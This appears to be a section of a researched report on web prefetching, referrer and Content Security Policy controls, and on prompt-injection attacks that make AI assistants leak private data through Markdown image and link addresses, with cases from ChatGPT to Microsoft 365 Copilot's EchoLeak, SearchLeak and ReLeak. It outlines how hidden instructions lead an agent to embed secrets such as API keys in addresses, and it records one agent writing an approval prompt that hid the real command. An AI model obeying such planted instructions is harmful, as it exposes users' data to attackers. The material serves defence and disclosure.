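The assumption is reasonable for most shared links. People usually copy an address from the site that created it, so the site already has the information the address contains. A preview request reveals to the site that someone is sharing the link, and perhaps an IP address, but the link's address rarely gives the site new information. That is why the 2020 study could focus on IP addresses and copied files.

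The assumption fails when an AI agent writes the address. Because of the risk of data exfiltration, Slack now advises developers to consider turning off previews for messages written by a language model.

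## What do browsers load before a click, and how was it restricted?

Before a click, browsers can do anything from looking up a server to loading a whole page in a hidden tab. In 2005 a Google program that loaded links in advance deleted people's data, and today's browsers choose more carefully what to load. They also reveal less about the user and the page that a request came from. These changes do little to protect private data in the requested address itself. A website can limit where that data can be sent by giving the browser a list of the servers its pages may contact.

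### Four ways to load ahead

To open a page, a browser looks up the server's IP address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connects to the server, sets up encryption and requests the page. It can do any of this before the user clicks a link. W3C's *Resource Hints* (2019), a draft from the web's main standards body, defines four hints that a website can give the browser. The table follows the descriptions in MDN's *Speculative loading*.

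| Technique | What the browser does early | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|
| DNS prefetching | Looks up the domain | DNS servers learn the domain name |
| Preconnecting | Looks up the domain and opens a connection | The website's server also learns the user's IP address, but not the path or query |
| Prefetching | Requests the page as well | The website's server learns the full address |
| Prerendering | Loads the page in an invisible tab, with its images and scripts | Other companies whose images or scripts are on the page also receive requests |

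A DNS lookup alone can leak data contained in the domain name, because the domain's owner can run the DNS server that answers the lookup.

Chrome also makes its own predictions about where the user is going as they type in the address bar, according to Google's *Prerender pages in Chrome for instant page navigations* (2022). It preconnects when its confidence passes 30% and prerenders the page above 50%. For someone who nearly always opens Google Sheets after typing "sh", those two letters are enough to trigger prerendering. The site learns little from this, since the user has usually been there before.

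Browsers don't automatically prefetch every link on a page. *Speculation Rules changed my mind about prefetching*, a post by the software developer Dries Buytaert, explains that this is because prefetching a sign-out link would sign the visitor out.

### Google Web Accelerator

Google had shown the danger in May 2005 with Web Accelerator, a program that prefetched the pages behind links so that they would open faster. *Google Web Accelerator* (Jason, 2005), a post on the blog of the software company 37signals, explained that the program was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links labelled "delete this". Many web apps used a script in the page to ask the user to confirm a deletion, but the program ignored the script. Customers of Backpack, a 37signals product, reported that their pages were disappearing.

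Passwords didn't help, because the program ran on the computer of someone who had already signed in. One reader commented that the program had deleted important sales leads from a company database. Another reader could no longer use webmail, because the program followed the sign-out link every time they signed in.

Readers disagreed about who was at fault. Browsers fetch pages with GET requests, and the HTTP standard said that a GET request should not do anything except retrieve data. Apps were supposed to use another type of request, such as POST, for deletions, so several readers blamed the apps' developers. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals replied that the standard said "should not" rather than "must not", and that many developers had relied on the sign-in page to keep automated visitors out. Bicking, in *Breaking the Web We Have*, agreed that Google should have considered how websites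 really worked. He noted that Mozilla's browser prefetched only what a website had marked for prefetching.

37signals blocked Web Accelerator. eWeek reported that Google planned to contact the owners of affected sites and to work on a solution in the program itself. The program already skipped HTTPS sites, such as banks. That exception would cover most of the web today.

Developers learned from the episode to keep deletions and purchases away from ordinary links. Loading some addresses still triggers an action, and MDN's *Speculation Rules API* warns websites against prefetching any that add an item to a shopping cart, send a login code by text message or use up one of a reader's free articles. Browsers now mark prefetch requests with a header called `Sec-Purpose`, so a server can refuse them or delay the action.

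These precautions protect the website from unwanted changes, but private data in the address still reaches the server, even if the server refuses the prefetch.

### Chrome's current rules for prefetching

A website can now give the browser speculation rules, which list pages to load in advance or describe which links qualify. The rules are part of the HTML standard, which WHATWG maintains. Chrome and Edge support them, Safari has them behind a test setting, and Firefox does not.

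The website also chooses how soon the browser acts. With the "immediate" setting, Chrome loads the listed pages as soon as it reads the rules, up to 50 prefetches and 10 prerenders. With "moderate", it waits until the pointer has rested on a link for a fifth of a second. On phones, which have no pointer, Chrome may load a prominent link half a second after the user stops scrolling, even if they never touch the link. Users can prevent preloading by turning off "Preload pages" in Chrome's settings. Chrome also stops preloading when the device is saving data, or when the battery is low and energy saver is on.

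Chrome has stricter rules for pages on other websites. It never prerenders them, and it uses a prefetched copy only if the user has no cookies from that site. Otherwise, the site could recognise a previous visitor who had not chosen to return.

A prefetch can still reveal the user's IP address, so Google built a proxy to hide it from the website. Hempenius, Baheux and Buettner explain in *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome* that Chrome opens an encrypted connection to the website through the proxy. The proxy can read the domain but not the full URL. The website receives the proxy's IP address, which matches the user's country, but no cookies and only limited information about the browser. Google's *Private prefetch proxy in Chrome for network administrators* adds that Chrome makes no DNS lookups that the local network could observe.

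Google Search uses the proxy to prefetch the first two results as soon as they appear. On computers, it prefetches the others when the pointer rests on them. Google (2025) found that prefetching the first two results saved 67 milliseconds on Android phones and 58.6 on computers. Other websites can use the proxy only if the user has turned on extended preloading, because the proxy lets Google learn about visits that don't otherwise involve it. In browsers without such a proxy, Google Search doesn't prefetch results.

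Like Gmail's image proxy, this design hides the person and passes on the full address. That is reasonable for search results, whose addresses the websites themselves published, but it would be a poor fit for links that an AI agent wrote. According to Google's guide, a page's speculation rules also apply to links added later, so a chat website that prefetched every outside link would prefetch the agent's links too. The cookie rule would not prevent this, since few users have cookies from an attacker's domain. However, Chrome ignores any speculation rules in text that a website inserts into a page by the most common method.

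### The Referer header

A request can also reveal the page it came from, because browsers send that page's address in the `Referer` header (the misspelling is part of the standard). For many years they sent the full address, including the path and query, unless the user was going from an encrypted (HTTPS) page to an unencrypted one. Mozilla (2021) called this default a relic of a time when people expected sensitive browsing to happen over HTTPS and the rest of the web did not use it.

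If the results page at `https://example.com/car_search/London` contained an advertisement from another company, the browser would request the advertisement from that company and include the page's address in the request header. The company would then learn the user's city. Similarly, a picture in a private document could reveal the document's secret link to whoever hosted the picture.

Websites can limit this with a setting called Referrer-Policy, but many never set one, so the browser's default applies. Under the new default, `strict-origin-when-cross-origin`, the advertising company receives only `https://example.com/`. The browser still sends the full address with requests to the same website, and it sends no address when going from an encrypted page to an unencrypted one.

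Browsers adopted the new default gradually. *Improving Privacy by Limiting Referrers* (2019), a post by the browser engineer Eric Lawrence, reported that Firefox had begun using it in October 2019, but only for requests to known trackers. Chrome was due to follow in version 80, but Google moved the change to version 85, released in 2020. Firefox extended the default to all websites in March 2021. The compatibility table *HTTP header* on Can I use shows that Safari has had it since version 15.

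A website can still choose a weaker policy and send full addresses to everyone. Mozilla's *intent-to-prototype* set out a plan for Firefox to ignore such policies on requests to other sites.

The policy shortens the address of the page the user is on, so it can hide the full address of an AI conversation from an image's host. It doesn't shorten the address the browser requests, so the host still receives any data in the image's own address.

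### Dangling markup

Attackers found a way to put private text into an image's address long before AI assistants existed. It can work on websites that display text from strangers, such as comments, without properly removing the HTML code in it, even if the websites block scripts. Google's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 61* describes the method, known as dangling markup. The attacker adds an image whose address has no closing quotation mark, so the browser treats everything up to the next quotation mark in the page as part of the address. If that includes private text, the browser sends it to the attacker's server when it requests the image. Some of the EFAIL attacks on encrypted email used the same trick.

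In May 2017, *Intent to Remove* (West, 2017) proposed that Chrome block any web address containing both a line break and a `<` character. HTML tags begin with `<`, so an address that has captured part of a page is likely to contain both, while a normal address rarely does. Chrome introduced the restriction in version 61 later that year. West also suggested it to the developers of Firefox and of WebKit, the software Safari uses to display pages. The Firefox proposal was still open eight years later.

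West intended the restriction to stop only one form of the attack. It has no effect on an agent that has read the private text and writes a complete, correctly formed address.

### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) does not depend on what the address looks like. It is a set of rules that a website sends with a page to limit where the browser may load content from. A website that keeps its pictures on a separate server could send this policy:

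```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; img-src 'self' https://images.example.com
```

The `img-src` rule lets the page load images from its own server and from `images.example.com`. The `default-src` rule covers the other types of content, which may come only from the page's own server. If someone manages to add an image from a different server, the browser checks the address against the list and blocks the request before sending it, so the other server receives nothing. The browser also checks redirects, so an allowed server can't redirect it to one that isn't on the list.

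AI chat products use Content Security Policy (CSP) rules to prevent leaks through images, but a trusted server that passes on what it receives can defeat them. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, describes CSP as an extra layer of protection rather than a first line of defence.

The draft covers most automatic fetches, but with some important gaps.

| What the page causes | Does CSP limit it? |
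|---|---|
| Loading images, fonts, video, styles or embedded pages | Yes, with a rule for each type |
| Requests by the page's scripts | Yes, with `connect-src` |
| Prefetching and preconnecting | Only if the policy contains `default-src` |
| DNS prefetching | Not reliably |
| Direct connections for calls (WebRTC) | Not fully |
| Opening a link after a click | No general rule |

A website whose policy omits `default-src` may therefore have much less protection than it appears to have. W3C gives the example of a policy that forbids all images, scripts and fonts but has no `default-src`. A page with this policy can still leak data through a prefetch, because no other rule applies to prefetching.

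The opposite mistake is to add a rule that is too permissive. A specific rule replaces the default for its type of content, so the policy `default-src 'none'; img-src *` lets images load from any server, and those image requests can carry data to any server. For prefetching, the browser accepts any server that at least one rule allows, so `img-src *` also lets data leave through prefetching.

The 2016 study *Data Exfiltration in the Face of CSP* tested popular browsers and found that page prefetching and DNS prefetching could often carry data out of a page despite the page's CSP. It also proposed fixes for browsers and changes to CSP. CSP once had a separate rule for prefetching, `prefetch-src`, but it no longer appears in any specification, according to MDN's *Content-Security-Policy*.

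### One list for every connection

West, in *Connection Allowlists*, argues that CSP divides up the problem in the wrong way. Its separate rules for images, fonts and scripts make little sense for preventing leaks, because data that escapes in a request for a font does as much harm as data that escapes in a request for an image. West proposed a single list for every connection a page can make:

```
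Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://images.example.com/*")
```

Here `response-origin` stands for the server that the page came from. The browser blocks connections to any other address, whatever their purpose.

Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) announced a public test in April and gave generative AI as one reason for it. Some websites now run code that a model has just written, and a connection allowlist can stop that code from sending data to an outside server. Sharma's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) lists prefetching, preconnecting, DNS prefetching, redirects and visits to new pages as covered in the first version, with WebRTC and some other connection types to follow. Google made the feature generally available in August (Google, *Chrome 152*, 2026).

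Connection Allowlists are still new, and websites can't rely on them alone. CentralCSP's *Connection Allowlists, a network egress sandbox in the browser* reported that neither Firefox nor Safari had signalled support. West's draft also blocks every redirect, which West expects to be too strict for many websites. Because the list applies to visits as well as automatic fetches, it may be better suited to a small frame that runs generated code than to a chat page whose answers link to sites across the web.

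Both kinds of list also work only when a browser makes the request. They do not affect link previews that a messaging company's server fetches or pages that an agent opens with its own tool.

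## How do images in an AI assistant's answer carry data out?

Most AI chat products can show pictures in their answers. The model writes the picture's address in its answer, and the chat window fetches the picture as soon as it displays the text. If an attacker has tricked the assistant into putting private data in that address, the request delivers the data to the attacker's server. Researchers reported this flaw in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in spring 2023, and OpenAI disclosed it in another of its products in July 2026. Blocking remote images stops the leak, but an image proxy like Gmail's does not.

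### How text becomes a request

Language models write plain text. To show headings, lists, tables and computer code, chat products usually have the model write in Markdown, a notation that marks formatting with ordinary punctuation. For example, two asterisks on each side of a word make it bold. An image consists of an exclamation mark, a description in square brackets and an address in round ones:

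```markdown
![A red car](https://example.com/car.jpg)
```

The chat window translates this into HTML:

```html
<img src="https://example.com/car.jpg" alt="A red car">
```

The browser then requests the picture from `example.com` without the user clicking anything, as it does for any picture on a web page. Phone and desktop apps do much the same with their own display code.

Markdown suits chat because people can read it even before it is formatted, which helps when an answer arrives a few words at a time. Images improve some answers, such as a comparison of two cars. But image notation is a standard part of Markdown, so a developer who only wanted headings and tables may get image loading as well.

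### From a stranger's document to a server's log

The leak has five stages:

```
A document contains hidden instructions
  → the assistant reads it and also has access to private data
    → the answer includes an image address containing some of that data
      → the chat window requests the image
        → the attacker's server records the address
```

Suppose a user tells an assistant that they live in London, then asks it to summarise a web page about used cars. The page's author has hidden instructions for the assistant in the page. The summary looks normal, but it ends with an image whose address is `https://example.com/London.jpg`. When the chat window displays the summary, it requests the image, and the word "London" appears in the server's log. The attack is zero-click because it requires nothing from the user beyond ordinary use of the product.

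The user may see nothing unusual. The image can be a single transparent pixel, as in email tracking. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes a demonstration in which no picture appeared in the chat, but the request still reached the researchers' server. The leak can also happen some time after the assistant reads the document that causes it. In Rehberger's demonstration with Bing Chat, the image appeared only after a couple more turns of conversation.

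An attacker may be able to obtain anything the assistant can write in an answer. In 2023 that mostly meant the conversation and the page being discussed. Assistants have since gained memories of past chats, access to files and connections to other services, so the same flaw now exposes much more data.

### How four companies responded in 2023

Roman Samoilenko found the flaw in ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes Samoilenko's attack as relying on users pasting in text copied from a malicious website. Rehberger discovered the flaw independently a few days later and reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April.

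Bing Chat could answer questions about the web page open in the user's browser. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that an attacker needed only a single comment or advertisement on that page to steal other information from it, along with a summary of the conversation. Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed the problem, though he later dated the fix to May. He found that Bing Chat now had a Content Security Policy (CSP) that let it load images from only a few trusted domains, including four Bing addresses, so it could still show pictures it had generated for the user.

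OpenAI had recently introduced plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services such as web page readers and travel sites. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker no longer needed the user to paste in malicious text, because a plugin could bring it into the conversation. According to *ChatGPT Plugins*, his account of the case, OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no changes.

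Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* reported that Anthropic fixed the same flaw in Claude. Google fixed it in a tool for developers trying out its models. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* records that Google accepted the report 22 minutes after receiving it on 30 August and confirmed the fix on 19 October. Google rated the impact as high but the likelihood as low. Meanwhile, OpenAI's decision was still "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)*.

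None of these companies had solved prompt injection, but Microsoft's policy still worked because the browser blocks the image whether or not someone has tricked the model.

### OpenAI's check and the apps that lacked it

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes a check that OpenAI introduced in December 2023. ChatGPT's website began to send each image's address to an OpenAI service named `url_safe`, and loaded the image only if the service marked the address as safe. Only OpenAI knew how `url_safe` made its decisions, whereas anyone can read a website's CSP in their browser. Rehberger found that small amounts of data could still leak.

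The more serious problem was that OpenAI had put the check in the website's code, so every other app needed its own version, and the iPhone app had none. Rehberger guessed that OpenAI did this to display answers without delay. He suggested checking addresses on OpenAI's servers instead, which would have protected every app at once.

In 2024 OpenAI's Android and macOS apps also lacked the check, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. ChatGPT gained a memory that year, which carries notes from one conversation into later ones. Rehberger showed that a malicious website could plant instructions in this memory. The macOS app would then leak what the user typed and what ChatGPT replied, in that conversation and in every new one. In May he had reported that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety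 issue rather than a security issue. He demonstrated the full leak in June, and OpenAI fixed the image loading in September. Websites could still plant memories, but they could no longer use images in the macOS app to collect the user's messages.

Anthropic fixed a similar leak through images in Claude's iPhone app in December 2024, according to Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a running list of such cases.

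OpenAI's check also had weaknesses, several of which Rehberger reported in October 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* (August 2025), some of them still worked, and a malicious PDF could expose the user's recent conversations and stored memories. OpenAI strengthened the check around that time.

### Coding assistants

A coding assistant reads a developer's files and often runs commands on their computer. Many projects keep passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`, and anyone who gets them may be able to use the company's databases or cloud services. Developers also regularly open code written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in its comments.

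GitHub Copilot Chat, an extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, was an early case. Rehberger reported in February 2024 that a malicious source file could make it leak the chat history through an image. GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* says the extension apparently stopped displaying Markdown images. Willison, in *GitHub Copilot Chat*, a comment on Rehberger's post, says more narrowly that the fix blocked images from untrusted domains. Willison also listed earlier products with the same flaw: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM.

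The flaw then appeared in newer assistants that could open files without being asked. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code* showed that instructions in a web page or code comment could make Sourcegraph's assistant, Amp, read the `.env` file and leak its contents. The attacker therefore didn't need the user to have mentioned anything secret. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw quickly after Rehberger reported it in June 2025.

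Continue, an open-source assistant, had the same problem. The security firm VerSprite reported it on 20 August 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day. Continue now asks the user before loading an outside image and restricts access to certain files, according to VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue*. Restricting file access limits the damage if an attacker finds another way to send data out.

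The AI chat in Eclipse Theia, an open-source framework for building code editors, loaded images from any address, so a malicious project could leak files and conversations. Theia's developers chose a different remedy in version 1.71.0, which turns off the AI features in projects the user has not marked as trusted. According to *CVE-2026-22551* (2026), an entry in GitLab's database of software flaws, this change stops the known attack. It may help less when hidden instructions reach a trusted project from outside, for example in a web page.

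The flaw reappeared in the Codex app for macOS from OpenAI, the company that had first declined to fix it. The app automatically fetched remote images in the model's answers, and instructions hidden in material from a connected tool could exploit this. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists API keys (passwords that one program uses to access another), source code and data from connected tools among the information at risk. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026) shows that OpenAI issued the public notice on 6 July 2026.

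The table includes several further cases, discussed below. Dates are when the researcher reported the flaw, unless marked otherwise.

| Product | Date | Data within reach | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | April 2023 | The open web page and the conversation | Limited images to a few trusted domains by June 2023 |
| ChatGPT | April 2023 | The conversation, and later also memories and past chats | Called image display a feature, then added a check to the website in December 2023 and the macOS app in September 2024 |
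| GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code | February 2024 | The chat history | Restricted Markdown images by June 2024 |
| Cline | May 2025 | The conversation and files such as `.env` | Had not fixed it more than 90 days later |
| Amp | June 2025 | The conversation and files such as `.env` | Fixed it quickly |
| GitHub Copilot Chat on GitHub's website | June 2025 | Code and security reports in private projects | Turned off images by 14 August 2025 |
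| Continue | August 2025 | The conversation and local files | Began asking before loading images, and restricted certain files, within a day |
| Microsoft Copilot Chat | October 2025 | An API key in the developer's files | Said it was not a vulnerability, because the attack needed unusual user actions, did not work reliably and triggered warnings |
| Google Antigravity | November 2025 | Files such as `.env` | Called it intended behaviour and a known issue, because the agent can read files and display Markdown |
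| Eclipse Theia | June 2026 (published) | The project and the conversation | Turned off AI features in untrusted projects |
| OpenAI Codex for macOS | July 2026 (published) | API keys, source code and data from connected tools | Issued a public notice |

### Vendors that called the behaviour intended

Google released Antigravity, a code editor built around an AI agent, in November 2025. It was based on Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed. Rehberger had reported the image leak to Windsurf that May. Within a week of Antigravity's release, he used the same method to extract secrets from a `.env` file, as Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes.

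Another researcher who reported the image leak said that Google had labelled it intended behaviour. *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025) recounts a similar reply to a report about a different attack on Antigravity. Google answered within a day and linked to a page of known issues, which covered leaks through Markdown images. On that page, which Willison quoted on Hacker News, Google said the agent was "cautious in accessing sensitive files" but acknowledged that nothing enforced this caution. Google did not pay rewards for reports of the problem, but said it was working on fixes.

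In June 2026 Antigravity still loaded remote images in its chat. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) used a malicious web page to make Antigravity send out an API key. They observed that vendors had begun to classify such leaks as expected behaviour, partly because the vendors assumed a person would notice something wrong and stop it.

Microsoft gave more detailed reasons for rejecting Checkmarx's report about Copilot Chat. It said the attack required several actions that users would not take by default, did not work reliably in different environments, and set off warnings. It also cited a principle it calls Workplace Trust, which assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. Checkmarx agreed that it could be difficult to get the agent to read a malicious page, but said no further action was needed once the agent had read it. Microsoft's principle applies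 better to a program the user decides to run than to an online article the agent reads for them. Microsoft still passed the report to its engineers to see whether they could make the behaviour more visible to users.

xAI also declined to treat the problem as a security flaw. Over several weeks in 2024, Rehberger answered its questions about prompt injection and data leaks in Grok, and xAI then closed all of the reports as "informational".

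These vendors are right that there is no simple way to stop the model from following hidden instructions. But ordinary software controls whether the chat window loads images from an unknown server, and several competitors have changed this behavior, some in a day and others in a few months.

### Would the email remedies help?

Gmail's image proxy would not prevent this leak, because it passes on the full image address, as it does with email. If the assistant wrote `https://example.com/London.jpg`, the attacker would still receive the word "London". The proxy would hide the user's IP address, but an attacker who is stealing an API key has little need for it.

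Having a proxy keep copies of images would not help either. The proxy can reuse a copy when someone requests the same address again, but it has no copy for an address that contains fresh data, so it has to contact the attacker's server.

Apple's approach of downloading images in advance could make the leak worse, because data could get out even if the user never looked at the answer.

A stricter proxy refuses addresses that it has not approved. GitHub has used one, called Camo, for pictures in project descriptions. When a developer saves a file containing an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with one on its own server and adds a signature, a code that only GitHub can produce for that address. Camo rejects any request without a valid signature, and GitHub's CSP stops the browser from loading images directly from outside servers. An assistant that composes a new address cannot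 sign it, so in principle it can't make Camo send the data.

This did not fully protect Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. In June 2025, Omer Mayraz of the security company Legit Security found a way to leak private information using only image addresses that GitHub had already signed. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* reports that he obtained the description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. He also got Copilot to search a victim's code for access keys to Amazon's cloud service and leak the result. He put the instructions in a hidden comment on a proposed code change, and they affected any user who asked Copilot about the change. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories* notes that the same comment let him control what Copilot told other users. GitHub responded by turning off all images in Copilot Chat.

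**Blocking remote images** prevents this leak because the app never sends the image request. Google's Gemini app removes outside images from the model's answers, according to Checkmarx. The block has to cover every app and every way of writing an image, since HTML and Markdown have several. Users lose product photos and other pictures from the web, but an app can still show images that it generates and stores itself. Bing Chat's policy worked this way, although a list of trusted domains can leave gaps, as one later did in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

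Blocking images doesn't stop the assistant from writing a link with private data in its address. The user then has to click the link, which gives them a chance to notice, but the link's visible text can hide its address. Checkmarx reported this risk in Gemini on 5 October 2025. Google closed the report four days later, saying a fix was not feasible and the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google removes links to websites it knows are malicious, but a newly registered domain will not be on its list.

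**Asking first** can also work if the product shows where the request will go and doesn't send it until the user agrees. Email programs usually offered to load all of a message's pictures at once, so the reader learned little about any one of them. In an AI chat, the user also has to recognise private data in an image address that may be long and unreadable. Someone in the middle of a task may approve the request without checking it.

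The agent should not write the approval prompt itself. In Odson and Morris's test, Antigravity asked for approval in harmless-sounding words without showing the command it would run or the server it would contact, and the user agreed. Odson and Morris concluded that a permission prompt protects people only if it names the actual command and destination. Ordinary code in the chat window can display the real address because it has that address before it sends the request.

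Users of coding assistants can also require approval before the assistant opens a file. Embrace The Red's *Cline* recommends this for the coding assistant Cline, but warns that it only limits what an attacker can bring into the conversation. If the conversation already contains a password, an image can still leak it.

### Why the flaw keeps returning

Developers often focus their security work on the model and its tools. They may write careful instructions, restrict which tools the model can use and log each use. Chi (2026), in *Data exfiltration via Markdown image tags*, points out that these measures don't cover the chat window, which makes the image request itself. Chi works for a company that sells security products for AI, but the cases above support the point.

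Development teams also tend to get image loading as part of a general Markdown display, without separately deciding to allow it, so they have to know about the leak to switch it off. In 2023 Rehberger suggested that chat products should build images as a dedicated feature instead of relying on Markdown for convenience. Teams would then have to decide where images may come from.

Before language models, the makers of most code editors had little reason to treat the editor's output as hostile. VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak*, about a similar flaw in the CodeGPT extension, notes that traditional developer tools didn't process untrusted prompts or display model-generated content. An assistant built into the editor does both, and it runs in the same environment as the developer's passwords.

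Even within one company, a fix for one product may not reach the next. Google's Gemini app was already blocking outside images when Google released Antigravity, which loaded them. OpenAI had spent more than two years improving its check for ChatGPT before it disclosed the leak in Codex. Earlier in 2026, Rehberger had warned on Embrace The Red that some of OpenAI's developers might not know about the company's protections or use them. He had often seen this in his work on security teams.

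Smaller projects may have nobody to handle security reports. Rehberger reported the leak in Cline through the project's security page on 29 May 2025. After 35 days without a reply, he posted a public notice that nobody was reading the security reports. The project closed that notice the same day but did not discuss a fix with him. He published the flaw after more than 90 days, leaving out the central part of the attack because users were still exposed. By then the product's website listed more than two million downloads.

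## Why have lists of trusted domains failed to stop leaks through images?

A list of trusted domains stops a leak only if the request ends at a trusted server. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a list, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers reported three leaks in which a Microsoft service on the list passed private data to an outside server. Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired, and a later attack got past the filter that enforced the list. Both companies fixed the flaws, but Microsoft's search engine, Bing, passed on data in two leaks reported within months of each other.

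### What a developer assumes about a trusted domain

An allowlist names the only destinations that software may contact. AI products often apply one twice. First, a filter removes links and images with unlisted addresses from the assistant's answer. Then the browser uses the website's Content Security Policy (CSP) to block any image request that the filter missed.

If a chat website allows images only from `images.example.com`, an attacker can still trick the assistant into putting the word "London" in an address on that server, and the browser will request that address. The developer accepts this because the word reaches only a server they trust.

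A developer who lists a domain as trusted assumes that its server will not pass requests on, and that the domain will stay with the same owner. Many useful services, such as link previews, image proxies and image searches, break the first assumption by design because they fetch addresses that someone else supplies. If one of them runs on a trusted domain, the browser contacts that listed server, which then contacts a server that is not on the list. Content Security Policy (CSP) can't stop the second request because the browser doesn't make it.

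Security engineers call it server-side request forgery when an attacker chooses the address that a server fetches. Taler (2026) notes in *SearchLeak* that this type of flaw was known for more than a decade before anyone used it against an AI assistant.

### EchoLeak

Companies use Microsoft 365 Copilot with Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. To answer an employee's question, it searches the emails, files, internal websites and chats that the employee can open. Outsiders can't use a company's Copilot, but they can email an employee, and Copilot may read that email while looking for an answer.

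Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found that such an email could make Copilot leak data through an image. The team named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the data at risk included the chat history and anything Copilot had fetched from the targeted company's files and mailboxes.

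The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Copilot's answer then contained an image address with private data in it, and the browser requested the image automatically. The request went to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches outside content, and that service contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had first found a SharePoint service that did the same, but unlike the Teams service, it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site.

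Ravia reproduces the list of servers from which Copilot's page could load images. Its 29 different entries included Teams, SharePoint, Bing and a server for LinkedIn pictures, and 11 of the entries covered every subdomain of a domain. Copilot presumably needed many of these for icons, profile photos and pictures in files, but with a list that broad, a single service at any of those domains could undo the protection. SharePoint was especially risky because each customer's site has its own address under `sharepoint.com`, so an attacker could have one too.

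The researchers also got past all of Microsoft's other defences: a classifier (a model trained to sort text) that checked incoming material for hidden instructions, a filter that removed outside links and images from answers, and citations that normally showed which emails Copilot had used.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. The earlier leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat also sent data without a click, but the user first had to paste in the malicious text or have the assistant read a page containing it. With EchoLeak, the attacker could email the text to the victim. Willison considered EchoLeak less novel, describing it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

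According to Willison, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had rolled out a fix by the time Aim Labs published its findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the publication to 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had not affected any customers. This is useful evidence because Microsoft runs Teams and could check its own records for suspicious requests.

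### SearchLeak

A year later, the security company Varonis found a similar leak in Copilot's search page for businesses. Microsoft lets a link open this page with a query already filled in. Copilot treated the query as instructions, so an attacker could put instructions in the link.

SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) required the victim to click that link, so it was not a zero-click attack. But the link led to a real Microsoft domain, so a careful reader had less reason to suspect it, and Taler says ordinary anti-phishing tools did not block it. After the click, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox and put what it found into an image address. The victim did not have to type or approve anything.

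Microsoft's filter was meant to turn any HTML in an answer into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. Copilot displays answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The list of allowed image servers included Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from elsewhere on the web to analyse them. Bing passed the data on by fetching the attacker's address.

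Even an email's subject line could be valuable, because many services put login codes there. Taler also lists meeting notes, salary information and acquisition plans among the data an attacker could reach. As in EchoLeak, the attacker could get only what the victim had permission to open, but a senior employee might have access to a large part of the company's files.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install (Windows Report, *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot SearchLeak Vulnerability That Could Expose Emails and Files*). Varonis published the details on 15 June 2026, a few days after the fix (McCann, 2026, *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path*). Taler does not mention any real attacks.

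### ReLeak

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which describes three more zero-click leaks in Copilot. As with EchoLeak, each began with a malicious email that the victim did not have to open. When the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed its hidden instructions. The data could then leave through an image, a saved file or a piece of code.

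The image path (CVE-2026-124115) again went through Bing. The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Microsoft's servers passed the request to an outside address. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, compares this route to SearchLeak's and notes that SearchLeak needed at least one click.

**The file path** (CVE-2026-124132) leaked data through Microsoft's servers rather than the browser. Copilot can save its work as a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services. The attacker's email made it save a file containing a link with private data in the address. Microsoft's servers then requested the link while processing the file in the background. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that in Cato's tests the request arrived between one and eight minutes after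 the chat had ended, although nobody had opened the file. Neither an image allowlist on Copilot's page nor closing the chat window would have stopped the request.

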